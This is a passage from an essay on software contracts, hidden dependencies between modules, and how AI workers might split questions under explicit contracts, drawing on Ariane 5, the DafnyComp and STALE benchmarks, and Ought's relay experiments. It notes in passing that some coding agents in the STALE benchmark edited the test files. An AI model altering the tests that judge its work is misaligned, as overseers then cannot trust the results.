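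A condition can also be true when somebody checks it and false by the time it matters. In Meyer's example, a client checks that a queue with limited space has room and then adds an item, as the contract requires. If several processors share the queue, another client may take the last space between the check and the addition. Meyer concluded that preconditions may need a different meaning when programs run in parallel. Workers who answer subquestions at the same time face the same problem if one relies on a figure that another is still revising.

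### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. It failed because the software in its inertial reference system, which works out the rocket's position and movement, tried to convert a number that was too large into a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. The number, called the horizontal bias, is related to horizontal velocity. The software had been written for Ariane 4, which flew a different trajectory that kept the number within the planned limits.

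Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, called this a "reuse specification error". They noted that the 16-bit limit appeared in an obscure part of a document but not in the code itself. They proposed a precondition on the conversion routine, requiring the horizontal bias to be no greater than a stated maximum. Any competent quality team, they argued, would then have checked every call to the routine and discovered that Ariane 5 did not meet the condition. They thought the precondition would probably have prevented the crash.

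Ken Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, replied that the proposed precondition would not have caught the error. It applied to a routine that took an integer, but the software failed earlier, while converting a floating-point number (a format that can hold fractions and very large values) to an integer. The precondition also had no lower limit, so it would have accepted large negative numbers that do not fit into 16 bits. Jézéquel and Meyer made these mistakes even though they already knew what had gone wrong. The original developers would have had to write the condition in advance, and they had considered such a large value improbable.

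Garlington's more serious objection is that a reviewer at the company that made the inertial reference system could have read a correct precondition and still had no figures to compare it with. The companies involved had deliberately left the Ariane 5 flight profile out of the system's specification because they assumed that it was not significantly different from Ariane 4's. Hoare's rule for joining two steps requires a condition on each side of the join. Jézéquel and Meyer wanted to write down the range of values the routine could accept, but the range the new rocket would produce was also missing.

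Garlington argued that an integrated test of the whole system would have revealed the fault without code changes or additional review, and the official inquiry had found such a test feasible. Jézéquel and Meyer also suggested that software could check its preconditions during testing. However, Garlington noted that the Ariane 5 tests did not reproduce the relevant conditions, so the checks would have detected nothing. Both sides accepted that the checks would probably have been switched off during flight.

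Jézéquel later responded that the article had been "much less ambitious" than Garlington made out. In an online discussion in 2000, Meyer agreed that Eiffel does not guarantee that programmers will avoid errors, but maintained that it prevents a large class of them. David Gillon, replying to Meyer (2000), said the engineers who built Ariane 5 had reused the whole inertial reference unit, including its hardware. If so, they had little reason to read its source code, where a precondition would have appeared.

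Garlington is more convincing on whether a precondition would have been enough. Jézéquel and Meyer are right that the limit should have been easy to find, but somebody who knew the new trajectory also had to see that limit. We cannot tell from one accident how often contracts prevent such failures, because their successes seldom lead to an inquiry.

### Can language models write contracts that fit together?

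To divide work among themselves by contract, AI systems will have to write contracts as well as follow them. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the DafnyComp benchmark. It uses Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier automatically checks code against its contracts.

The benchmark contains 300 programs, each a chain of two to five functions in which one function's output is the next one's input. The functions come from solutions to programming puzzles. Every program originally had contracts that the verifier accepted. Xu and colleagues removed only the contracts, then asked 13 language models to write new ones. A model succeeded if the verifier accepted the whole program.

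Almost all the contracts were valid Dafny, but very few of the programs passed. Given eight attempts at each program, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 per cent. Nine of the 13 models solved less than 1 per cent, including three that solved none. The preprint gives an average of 3.69 per cent, although the scores it lists for the individual models average about 1.3 per cent. For the conference version, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added 100 programs with more complex connections between functions. They report a best score of 2 per cent on the original kind of chain, with most models below 1 per cent.

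In one failure, the code for digitSum, a function that adds up the digits of a number, was correct, but the model left out the postcondition that the result is never negative. The next function required a non-negative number. The verifier could use only what the contract stated, so it rejected the program even though both functions worked. Xu and colleagues examined 900 failures and attributed 39.2 per cent to contracts that broke in this way when functions were combined. In another 21.7 per cent, the code and the conditions contradicted each other. In 14.1 per cent, the model failed to sustain an argument over several steps, such as a loop invariant. The rest had various causes, including syntax errors and timeouts.

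Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores to "a fundamental architectural limitation" of the models, but the way they built the benchmark casts doubt on this. They had Claude Sonnet 4 translate the programs into Dafny piece by piece, contracts included, and revise each one up to ten times in response to the verifier's error messages. This produced verified versions of 564 of the 1,200 programs (47 per cent). On the finished benchmark, the same model solved only 3.33 per cent with eight attempts, even though it had written the original contracts for every program in the set. The tasks differ, because during translation the model could also adjust the code to suit the contracts. Still, the gap suggests that a model which struggles to write compatible contracts in one go may do much better when a checker shows it where they are incompatible.

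Even a perfect score would not show that the contracts were useful. A verifier will accept any postcondition for a function whose precondition is impossible to meet, because no valid call can violate it. Passing verification shows that the contracts are consistent with the code and with each other, but someone still has to judge whether they describe what the program is meant to do.

The 13 models in the preprint were all available by September 2025, and later systems are much stronger, so these scores are weak evidence of what AI systems can do in late 2026. More recent results mostly concern a different task, in which the model receives the contracts and has to supply the missing steps of the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model's score on DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs that tests this task,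 rose from about 68 to about 89 per cent. Connections between parts still seem to matter in larger projects. In *VeriSoftBench*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 500 proofs from real software projects and found that success correlated strongly with how much a proof depended, directly or indirectly, on other parts of the project.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that did best in the DafnyComp preprint, completed about 86 per cent of the DafnyBench proofs when it was given the contracts and used a system called *DafnyPro* (2026). When it had to write contracts for chains of functions without that system, its success rate was 7 per cent. The programs and the available tools also differed, so the need to write contracts explains only part of the gap.

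## Hidden coupling: dependencies the interface does not state

A verifier caught the missing postcondition in the contract for digitSum, but most software has no such verifier. Without one, the next function would have worked until somebody rewrote digitSum to return −1 for invalid input. It depended from the start on digitSum never returning a negative number, but the interface did not state this.

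Programmers began classifying dependencies between modules in the 1970s and later found signs of hidden ones in the histories of large systems. In 2026, researchers published a test for the failures hidden dependencies cause when two coding agents work at the same time.

### Coupling from loose to tight

Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974), in *Structured design*, used "coupling" for how strongly a connection ties two modules together, which depends partly on what passes between them. Data coupling is the loosest, as when one module reads a line of text and passes it to another. Some data coupling is unavoidable, because modules that shared no data would not form a single system. Control coupling is tighter, because one module directs another's work. For example, a module might set a switch called PARSE to tell another module whether to split a command into its components before returning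 it. Stevens and colleagues would replace the module that receives the switch with two simpler ones, one that returns split commands and one that returns whole commands. In the tightest kind, which they called hybrid coupling, one module modifies another's code.

Coupling also tightens when a connection bypasses a module's normal interface and refers to something inside it. Suppose a module called READT reads a line from a terminal. It gets the terminal's address from TERMADDR, a variable inside GETCOMM, the module that fetches commands. A programmer then adds GETDATA, which has to read data from a different terminal. To use READT, GETDATA must change TERMADDR, and GETCOMM may then read its next command from the wrong terminal. Changing the address back afterwards does not prevent this if the two modules can run at the same time. Passing the address to READT as an input removes the problem.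 READT still depends on being given the right address, but anyone who uses it can now see that dependency in its interface.

Shared data creates many possible connections between modules. If M modules share a block of N variables, Stevens and colleagues count N × M × (M − 1) paths along which a change or an error could spread. Three modules that share 25 variables have 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 such paths. The formula counts each pair of modules twice, because either module can affect the other, and it includes variables that a module never uses. It therefore counts the paths a cautious programmer might have to rule out, and the number of real dependencies may be far smaller.

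This scheme can miss hidden coupling because Stevens and colleagues defined a connection as a reference to a label or address defined elsewhere. A module that assumes the list it searches is sorted may contain no more references than one that does not. Parnas's definition of connections as assumptions covers this case, but a programmer cannot find an assumption by looking for labels.

### Connascence

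In *Comparing Techniques by Means of Encapsulation and Connascence* (1992), the software consultant Meilir Page-Jones proposed a measure of coupling that does not require one part of a program to refer to another. Two elements A and B are "connascent", from the Latin for "born together", if some possible change to A would require a change to B to keep the program correct. This resembles Parnas's thought experiment about which changes a programmer can safely make.

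Two elements can be coupled even if neither mentions the other. Suppose a company's data dictionary has separate entries for current and potential customers, and the company decides to record a fax number for both. It has to change both entries. Page-Jones described them as sharing a "phantom type", the general idea of a customer, which the dictionary does not contain. He noted that this problem had left many data dictionaries with inconsistent entries.

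Page-Jones sorted connascence by what the two elements must agree on. *Connascence and Java*, a later summary based on his books, lists nine forms. Five are static, which means they concern the program's text, and four are dynamic, which means they concern what happens when it runs. Most of the examples below are made up.

| Form | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Static | If a programmer renames the variable i, every line that uses i must change |
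| Type | Static | If i becomes a letter instead of a number, a line that sets it to 7 must change |
| Meaning | Static | Two modules must both read 0 as "no limit" |
| Algorithm | Static | One module compresses a file, and another must expand it by the matching method |
| Position | Static | A function expects the day before the month, so every caller must supply them in that order |
| Execution | Dynamic | In Parnas's second index program, ALPH must run before ITH |
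| Timing | Dynamic | One module stops waiting after 30 seconds, so another must reply sooner |
| Value | Dynamic | Two modules each store the tax rate and must hold the same figure |
| Identity | Dynamic | Two modules must update the same shopping basket, not two identical copies |

Some forms of coupling are much easier to find than others. A text editor can find every use of a name. Page-Jones contrasted this with a program that has a class for birds and a "fly" function for almost every kind of bird. In the program, ostriches count as birds but cannot fly. A function that accepts any bird and calls "fly" on it will work until somebody passes it an ostrich. Its correctness depends on the whole family of bird classes, including ones that other programmers may add later, and a search for the function's name would not reveal this.

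Page-Jones advised designers to remove unnecessary connascence and then keep as much of the rest as possible inside modules. He thought the implicit forms probably caused programmers the most trouble, but he had no measurements and called for experiments to test this.

### Where a dependency can be seen

In a search for hidden coupling, where a dependency is visible matters more than how strong it is. If it is stated in the interface, a worker can learn about it without opening the other module. For example, the repaired version of READT takes a terminal address as an input, so the dependency is visible in its interface.

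An unstated dependency may still be visible in the code. The original READT got an address from inside GETCOMM, and anyone who read both modules, or a tool that traces references, could discover this. The code of Jan's compiler would likewise have shown that it relied on Johan's control block. These dependencies are hidden only from people who see nothing but the interface, as is normally the case for a worker in a question tree.

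The dependencies that are hardest to find are visible only in the program's behaviour. Suppose a function is documented as returning a customer's orders, with no specified sequence, but happens to return the newest first because of how the database stores them. Another programmer who needs the latest order takes the first item on the list. A reader could study both pieces of code without noticing a problem, because neither sorts the orders. If somebody later reorganises the database, the program may start showing customers an old order as their latest.

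Hyrum's law holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of the system's observable behaviors, even those its contract doesn't specify. It is named after a Google engineer who worked on widely shared code and found that even the simplest changes could break distant systems. Speed is a common example. A contract may not specify a response time, but users get used to a certain speed and design their programs around it. In the extreme case, users depend on every detail of the code, including its bugs, so the maintainers cannot safely correct anything.

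Hyrum's law is compatible with Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule, although they seem to conflict. Meyer's rule lets a supplier change anything the contract doesn't promise, while Hyrum's law predicts that such a change will still break somebody's program. The contract determines who has to repair the program, but it doesn't prevent the break.

The law also depends on having many users. A library used by thousands of programs has almost no private details left, while a function with one caller may have many. An answer to a subquestion usually goes to one asker, so most of its incidental features will probably do no harm, though that asker can still rely on something the worker never promised.

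### Traces in the history of large systems

If a dependency appears in neither the interface nor the code, the record of past changes may still reveal it. Gall, Hajek and Jazayeri, in *Detection of Logical Coupling Based on Product Release History* (1998), pointed out that engineers often "just know" which modules they must edit for a certain kind of change. They tried to recover this knowledge from 20 releases of a telephone switch's software over 21 months. The system had over 10 million lines of code in roughly 1,500 to 2,300 programs, which its makers had grouped into modules and eight subsystems.

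Gall and colleagues listed the releases in which each program's version number had changed, then looked for programs with matching sequences of releases. They called a match "logical coupling" and found it without analysing the code itself. In one example, two programs from different subsystems changed in the same eight releases.

Some matches will be coincidences. Suppose 2,000 unrelated programs each have an even chance of changing in any release. Over eight releases, any two of them have a 1 in 256 chance of changing in exactly the same releases. But 2,000 programs form about two million pairs, so nearly 8,000 pairs would match by chance. The real programs also tended to change in the same busy releases, which makes coincidences more likely. Gall and colleagues trusted long matches more than short ones for this reason.

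Gall and colleagues also checked matches against the reports in which programmers explained their changes. If two programs had changed because of the same bug report, the researchers accepted the dependency as real. In their worked example, three programs all received a fix for one bug between releases 2 and 4, and another fix for the same bug between releases 6 and 7, probably because the first repair had missed some of the affected code. They reported that their method had found bugs of this sort in the telephone switch, where programmers fixed a bug in one release and then had to fix it in other parts of the system a couple of releases later. They described the results as preliminary and did not say what proportion of the matches the change reports confirmed.

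Cataldo, Mockus and colleagues (2009), in *Software Dependencies, Work Dependencies, and Their Impact on Failures*, compared how well three kinds of dependency accounted for customer-reported faults: logical dependencies, work dependencies between developers, and syntactic dependencies, which are visible in the code. Their data came from two projects at two companies, covering 154 developers and eight years of work in total. More dependencies of any kind went with more faults, but logical dependencies explained most of the variation. Workflow dependencies also had more effect than syntactic ones.

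Cataldo and colleagues followed up earlier findings that the faults customers encounter often come from violated dependencies that developers had not recognised. Their results fit that explanation, but the study was observational, so other explanations are possible. A difficult part of a program might contain more faults and also need more changes elsewhere, even if nobody had overlooked a dependency. Also, not every logical dependency is hidden, because two programs that openly call each other may also change together.

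In later research, most co-changes did not correspond to structural dependencies in the code. This could mean that hidden coupling is common, or that many co-changes happen for no important reason. One group of researchers tried to introduce a tool for viewing co-changes in industry, but the experts there rejected it because the useful signals were too hard to pick out from the noise. Even an accurate tool could only warn people about a dependency after they had changed the parts together several times, and a new question tree has no such history.

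### Faults at interfaces

In the mid-1980s, Perry and Evangelist classed 68 per cent of the faults they analysed in one large real-time system as interface faults (*An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults*). In a 1984 study, Victor Basili and B. T. Perricone attributed 39 per cent of errors to communication between routines within the program, according to IfSQ's *39% of errors caused by interfacing*.

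Both figures suggest that programmers make a large share of their mistakes where parts meet, but an interface fault need not involve hidden coupling. IfSQ uses the 39 per cent figure to support two code inspection rules, that programmers should check a function's inputs and should not ignore a status code that reports an error. A programmer who ignores a documented error code has broken a stated rule, so a better contract would not necessarily help. The two studies examined different systems and may have defined interface faults differently, so the gap between 39 and 68 per cent is weak evidence of whether interfaces became more or less troublesome.

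### How a new solution can create a hidden dependency

Faults and version histories reveal a dependency only after it has caused trouble or extra work. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) set out to detect such failures as soon as somebody combines the parts. Their benchmark, STALE, tests pairs of code changes, or *patches*, that coding agents write without seeing each other's work.

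They illustrate the problem with a service that keeps prices in a database. At first, the service reads every price from the database and writes every new price to it. Agent A's task is to make the service faster by adding a *cache*, a store of prices that the service has already looked up. A changes get_price to check the cache first. If the price isn't there, get_price fetches it from the database and keeps a copy in the cache. A also changes update_price to write the new price to the database and then delete the cached copy, so the next call to get_price fetches the new price.

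Agent B starts from the same original program and cannot see the cache. B's task is to let users change many prices at once, so B adds a function called bulk_update that writes them straight to the database. The two patches do not edit the same lines, so the version-control program Git merges them without reporting a conflict. If item x costs 100 at the start, the merged program then behaves as follows:

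| Step | Price of x in the database | Price of x in the cache | Price returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | None | |
| get_price looks up x | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| bulk_update sets x to 80 | 80 | 100 | |
| get_price looks up x again | 80 | 100 | 100 |

The last line should return 80. With A's patch alone, the program changes prices only through update_price, which always clears the old copy. With B's patch alone, there is no cache, so get_price reads 80 from the database. The fault appears only when the program contains both the cache and a second way of changing prices.

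B has broken the rule that every price change must also clear the cached copy. A created that rule by adding a cache, and followed it in update_price, the only function that changed prices at the time. The rule did not exist when the agents started work, so nobody could have found it by studying the original program. Whoever assigned the tasks could have required all price changes to go through update_price, but there was no obvious reason to do so while that function only wrote to the database. After the merge, anyone who reads both patches can see the dependency.

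### The test for interference

To separate these failures from ordinary mistakes, Xia and colleagues run the same tests on each patch alone and on the two patches together. Let F₁ be the set of tests that fail with the first patch alone, F₂ the set that fail with the second alone, and F₁₂ the set that fail with both. The interference score is

Δ = |F₁₂ \ (F₁ ∪ F₂)|

Δ is the number of tests that pass with each patch alone but fail with both. A single defect may cause several failures, so Xia and colleagues also record whether Δ is greater than zero. They merge the same patches they tested alone instead of asking the agents for new ones, so chance variation between an agent's attempts cannot produce the difference between the solo and merged results.

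The benchmark applies this idea to three sets of tasks, all based on Django, a widely used framework for building websites. In the synthetic tasks, Xia and colleagues added four small helper functions to a copy of Django and asked an agent to write code that called them. Meanwhile, a script that the agent could not see changed some of the helpers' interfaces by renaming them, adding a required input, or changing the type of result they returned. When the script renamed helpers or added required inputs, the merged code always failed on exactly as many helpers as the script had changed.

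Xia and colleagues then gave the agent a message of about 130 tokens (words or parts of words) describing the finished changes, and the average number of failures fell from 2.50 to 0.04. If the script changes one, two, three or four helpers equally often, it changes 2.50 on average, so without the message the agents failed about as often as the task allowed. This is unsurprising, because code that calls a function by its old name cannot work once that name is gone. The experiment shows that missing information caused the failures and that a short, accurate message prevented nearly all of them. It does not show how often real programmers or agents create such situations.

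A more realistic set of tasks used 12 existing Django helpers. One of them, phone2numeric, converts the letters in a phone number to digits. The script renamed it while GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, was writing a function to strip spaces and hyphens from a number and then call the helper. GPT-5.5 used the old name, so the merged program failed. Xia and colleagues tested three kinds of change to each helper, with three attempts at each task, and found interference in 105 of the 108 trials (97 per cent).

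In repeat trials where the agent received a message about the finished change, 89 of the 108 runs succeeded. Every run succeeded when the helper's return type had changed, but some runs involving required inputs failed. The agent sometimes responded to the message by editing the helper, which conflicted with the other patch. Among the runs that merged without a conflict, 93 per cent succeeded. These figures imply that about 12 of the 19 unsuccessful runs ended in a conflict that Git would have reported, so the message had made most of the remaining silent failures visible.

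### Why reviewed changes showed almost no interference

The third set of tasks came from Django's history. Xia and colleagues collected 685 *pull requests*, changes that contributors had proposed and Django's maintainers had accepted. They found 4,262 pairs that edited at least one file in common, and kept 417 that they could test from a shared starting point. An agent then attempted each task separately. They found interference in only one of the 834 runs, where a single test failed.

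Xia and colleagues had at first found much more interference. Some agents had edited the test files, so the benchmark could not apply the official tests consistently. The researchers had also tested each patch alone on only its own task's tests, but tested the merged patches on both tasks' tests. If B's patch broke one of A's tests by itself, the failure would first appear after the merge and look like interference. When the researchers discarded the agents' edits to the tests and ran both sets of tests every time, nearly all the apparent interference disappeared.

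The correction may also have hidden some real interference. Xia and colleagues chose tests that fail until somebody completes the relevant task, so a test of B's new feature will normally fail with A's patch alone. The formula then excludes that test, even if it passes with B's patch and fails after the merge. This happens in the price example, since any test that calls bulk_update will fail with A's patch alone because the function does not exist there. Unless the benchmark's software treats these tests differently from the published formula, the result for reviewed changes mostly concerns damage to features that Django already had. The tasks with 12 real helpers avoid the problem, because a run there counts as interference if the agent's own patch passes alone and then fails after the merge.

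There is separate evidence that the reviewed changes were compatible. When Xia and colleagues merged the human contributors' patches, the combined code passed the official tests for every pair they examined. The developers had probably resolved any conflicts before the maintainers accepted the changes, for example by writing the later patch to fit the earlier one. Xia and colleagues also excluded many conflicting pairs during selection. In one representative batch, they rejected about 36 per cent of candidates because the two patches made conflicting edits to the same text.

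The rates of 97 per cent and 1 in 834 are therefore compatible. For the constructed tasks, Xia and colleagues deliberately changed something the agent was about to use. For the reviewed pairs, they used tasks whose original solutions people had already made to work together. Neither figure estimates how often two agents working side by side will interfere with each other, because that depends on how often their tasks overlap and how often one agent changes something the other relies on. Xia and colleagues fixed both in advance. Measuring the everyday rate would require records of agents' parallel work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

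The success of the messages also applies only narrowly, because the benchmark generated them from finished changes, so they were accurate and complete. An agent still working on the price cache could have sent B only a plan or an unfinished patch, and Xia and colleagues did not test whether that would have been enough.

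## What a contract for a subquestion would contain

Someone who splits a question writes the instructions before the work is done, and so cannot tell the worker pricing the buses what the worker pricing the chargers will decide. A contract for a subquestion therefore has to state what the splitter already knows and require the workers to report what they decide along the way.

The five fields below adapt ideas from software. They are not an established standard, although some AI systems use parts of them.

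### Five fields

*Assumptions given* are the facts and choices the worker should treat as settled, such as a fleet of 100 buses and the current timetable. They correspond to preconditions, so the splitter is responsible if one is false. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses assumptions in this way for AI agents that call software tools. In one example, a policy service must supply valid authorization information, and the agent must then keep refunds within the authorized limit. The splitter should keep the list short, because a worker may come to depend on anything in it.

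*Assumptions chosen* covers points the question leaves open. The worker may settle them but must report each choice with the answer. An ordinary software contract has no such field, because its author fixes the terms before anyone calls the function. A subquestion needs one because the splitter may not know there is a choice to make. No worker could list every assumption behind an answer, so the contract needs a rule for what to report. A reasonable rule is to report a choice if another competent worker might have chosen differently and that would have changed the answer.

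*Units and form* specify whether the worker should return a single figure, a range or a table, and in which currency and which year's prices. The form also affects what the asker can do with the answer. If the worker returns a price for each way of charging the buses, the asker can choose the method later without asking again. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) includes a simple version of this field in its planning instructions, under which a language model gives each subtask an instruction and a "deliverable", meaning what the worker should return. The instructions have no entry for assumptions and instead require the subtasks to be independent.

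*What the asker may rely on* corresponds to a postcondition. Suppose a worker reports that 100 buses cost £48 million, including a bulk discount. The asker may add this figure to other costs, but should not divide it by five to price 20 buses, because a smaller order may not qualify for the discount.

This field can also include how reliable the answer has to be. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) does this for teams of AI agents that learn by trial and error. Each contract specifies a subtask and a required probability of success, so any agent that is reliable enough can take it on. Small risks add up quickly. If the asker needs ten correct answers and each is 95 per cent likely to be correct, the chance of getting all ten is about 60 per cent if the errors are independent, and could be as low as 50 per cent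 if they are not. The paper's method assumes that idle agents do not interfere with the one at work, so its probabilities do not account for that kind of hidden coupling.

The asker uses *What would make the answer void* to decide when to discard an answer instead of adjusting it. If bus prices rise by 3 per cent, the asker can add 3 per cent to the estimate. If the city chooses a different battery, somebody has to price the buses again. An answer can become void even though the worker did everything the contract required. Similarly, ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, treats a contract as active until either an assumption has definitely failed or the agent has definitely broken its guarantee.

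### Pricing a fleet of buses

Suppose the city planning electric buses needs 100 of them. Depot charging requires large batteries, while on-route charging works with small ones. All the figures here are invented.

| Design | Buses | Chargers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot charging | £60 million | £5 million | £65 million |
| On-route charging | £48 million | £12 million | £60 million |

The splitter asks one worker for the cost of the buses and another for the cost of the chargers, but does not say where the buses will charge. The first worker assumes small batteries and answers £48 million. The second assumes depot charging and answers £5 million. The total is £53 million, which is £7 million less than the cheapest fleet that would work. The buses would run flat during the day and have nowhere along the route to charge. With the opposite assumptions, as in the first version of this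 example, the total would have been £72 million.

Each answer passes its local check. A reviewer who looks up the price of 100 buses with small batteries will find that it is £48 million, and a reviewer who prices depot chargers will get £5 million. With contracts, the workers would have returned more than a number:

| Field | Buses | Chargers |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions given | 100 buses, current timetable, this year's prices | The same |
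| Assumptions chosen | Small batteries that top up along the route | All charging takes place overnight at the depot |
| Units and form | One figure in millions of pounds | The same |
| What the asker may rely on | The price of all 100 buses, to within 10 per cent | The price of all the chargers, installed, to within 10 per cent |
| What would make the answer void | Any other size of battery | Buses that cannot run all day on one charge |

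The clash shows up in the assumptions the workers chose. The asker has to compare them, because each worker sees only one column, but can do so without checking how either worker arrived at a price. The entries under "void" show that adjusting the total will not be enough. The asker has to choose a design and get a new price for the part that does not fit. If the city chooses on-route charging, it needs a new figure for the chargers, and the total becomes £60 million.

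The splitter could have prevented the clash by specifying the charging method or by asking both workers for prices under each design, but only by knowing in advance that the charging method mattered. The field for chosen assumptions is useful because it can reveal a choice the splitter did not foresee.

It still depends on a worker recognising the choice. Someone who has only installed depot chargers may not think of depot charging as an assumption. They might list the price of electrical cable and the cost of digging up the yard, and the entry would look complete. If neither worker mentions the charging method, the asker receives £48 million and £5 million and adds them as before.

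An assumption given to the workers can also hide a dependency. Suppose on-route buses spend so long charging that the city needs 110 of them to keep to its timetable. At £480,000 each, they cost £52.8 million, and the chargers bring the total to £64.8 million. On-route charging is then only £0.2 million cheaper than depot charging, instead of £5 million. Comparing the workers' assumptions would not reveal this, even if both had assumed on-route charging, because both had correctly used the given figure of 100 buses. The splitter had treated the fleet size as settled when it depended on the charging method. A worker who knew about the delays could have mentioned them, but the contract did not require anyone to check whether 100 buses were enough.

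### How far the comparison with software goes

Much of the reasoning about software contracts carries over to questions. A splitter can replace one worker with another who meets the same contract, and can trace a bad result either to a false assumption in the question or to a worker who broke a guarantee. The rules for parts that rely on each other also apply. The comparison is weaker for checking, because programmers have tools that people working in prose lack.

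Many programming languages have a type checker, a tool that rejects certain mismatches before a program runs, such as passing text to a function that takes a number. It works without any information about the program's purpose. No tool can check prose this way and reliably detect that two workers mean different things by "the cost of the fleet". Software can still check a contract's form. The planner in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* must return its subtasks in a strict format, so a program could detect a missing deliverable. However, the format doesn't show whether the subtasks are independent.

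A combined answer may also have no test. Xia and colleagues could run their merged price service and see that it returned 100 instead of 80, but nobody can run an estimate of £53 million to check it. The city could ask a manufacturer to quote for a complete system, but that would be a second way of answering the original question, and many questions have only one. A forecast may not be testable for years.

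A worker's judgement is also harder to specify than a function's output. The missing condition for digitSum was that its result is never negative, which a verifier can check. Suppose a subquestion is whether a manufacturer is likely to deliver the buses on time. A contract could require the worker to weigh the evidence fairly, but that is hard to check. It could instead require the worker to look up the manufacturer's last three orders, which is easy to check, but a worker could do that and still judge badly.

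Unlike functions, workers can object to a question. The worker pricing the chargers could reply that the cost depends on where the buses charge, and ask the splitter to decide. A contract could encourage this by allowing "the question leaves out something I need" as an answer.

### People who split problems and check steps

Ought ran an experiment in which people passed work to each other without an agreed contract. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes how 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, which require both mathematics and code. Each player had ten minutes, then handed a shared document of notes and the code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. Ought (2018) wanted to see what strategies people come up with when they don't have to use a tree of questions and answers.

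The players started 40 problems between September and November 2018 and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of these players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem. This suggests that the relay was inefficient, but the players spread their time unevenly, and nobody ran a rigorous comparison with people working alone. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on these problems than a person working alone, and thought that players might improve with practice.

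The longest attempt involved 41 players, and at the end one line of the code still handled the first digit of a number incorrectly. Ten minutes was too little time to find the mistake in such a large problem. One player recalled that finding a bug often required understanding both the problem and the code. The same player had sometimes opened ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spent the whole turn reading.

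This player made the most progress when somebody had already set out a self-contained job. One such job was to write a fast test for prime numbers, which did not require understanding the full problem. A contract for this job would also be easy to write. The worker receives a whole number and has to report, within a set time, whether it is prime. Finding a bug is much harder to specify because the cause could be anywhere in the program. Goldhaber, who led the project, later made a habit of first deciding what each part should return to whoever asked for it. He found that this clarified the interface and simplified the worker's job, which gives some practical support for specifying the form of the answer.

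In Ought's later study of arguments about film reviews, the participants checked steps instead of producing them. They used the evidence for each claim, and quotations chosen to undermine it, to estimate how likely the claim was to be true. Ought accepted an argument only if all its steps passed. At the most favourable settings, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, 11 of the 49 arguments with two layers passed, and 10 of those had true conclusions. But the method rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. At two other settings that Ought reported, only 60 per cent of the accepted claims were true.

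Ought also looked at nine false claims that the judges had accepted at a less strict setting. In eight, the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points described the reviewer's interest in the film's politics and excitement that it was spreading. Together they seemed to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The person arguing against the claim could use only quotations from the review, so they had no way to point out the gap.

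Judges could also be misled when they lacked context from outside the step. One reviewer called a film's activists "rich kids" and "brats", so a judge could reasonably think they were high-school students, but the reviewer mentioned elsewhere that one was a college graduate. In many of these cases, according to Ought, a quotation on its own could make a claim more than 60 per cent likely, but the full review would reduce this to less than 10 per cent. The relevant details could be spread across 5,000 characters, while a rebuttal had room to quote about 200. Ought proposed letting people explain their objections as well as quote, but had not tested this.

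People who check subquestion contracts would probably have similar trouble. The asker can compare two assumptions when both are listed, but an assumption nobody wrote down is a kind of missing evidence. The judges in this study were poor at noticing what was missing.

### Language models that split questions

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a 2023 paper by Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, measured how much accuracy a model loses when it answers subquestions separately. A model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions by splitting them into subquestions. When it wrote and answered all the subquestions in a single context, which is the text it can see while it works, it got 85.6 per cent of the questions right. When it answered each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original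 question, it got 81.8 per cent right. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning scored 86.0 per cent.

Poorly written subquestions may explain some of the difference. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, and sometimes repeated it unchanged after getting no answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues do not report how much this reduced accuracy.

Fresh contexts also kept misleading information away from the workers. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer to each question. Accuracy fell by 29.1 percentage points to 56.5 per cent with a single context, but by only 9.2 points to 72.6 per cent with fresh contexts. A worker could not defer to the user's opinion if the subquestion did not mention it. A splitter therefore has to avoid giving too much context in a contract as well as too little.

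The final answers also depended more on the written steps when the contexts were separate. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted a mistake into the steps, the answer changed for 33.6 per cent of questions with separate contexts, 28.7 per cent with a single context and 9.6 per cent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. An overseer gains little from checking steps that don't affect the answer, so a small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting for steps that do. These figures come from one model that is several generations old, so the size of the trade-off may have changed.

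The workers in that study could use each other's answers if a subquestion referred to them. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler built around such references. Suppose the task is to replace each word in a list with its length and then reverse the list. The model can create subproblem P-1 to find the lengths and P-2 to reverse the answer to P-1. The scheduler puts P-1 first and inserts its answer into P-2, so the worker on P-2 sees a list of numbers and doesn't need the words.

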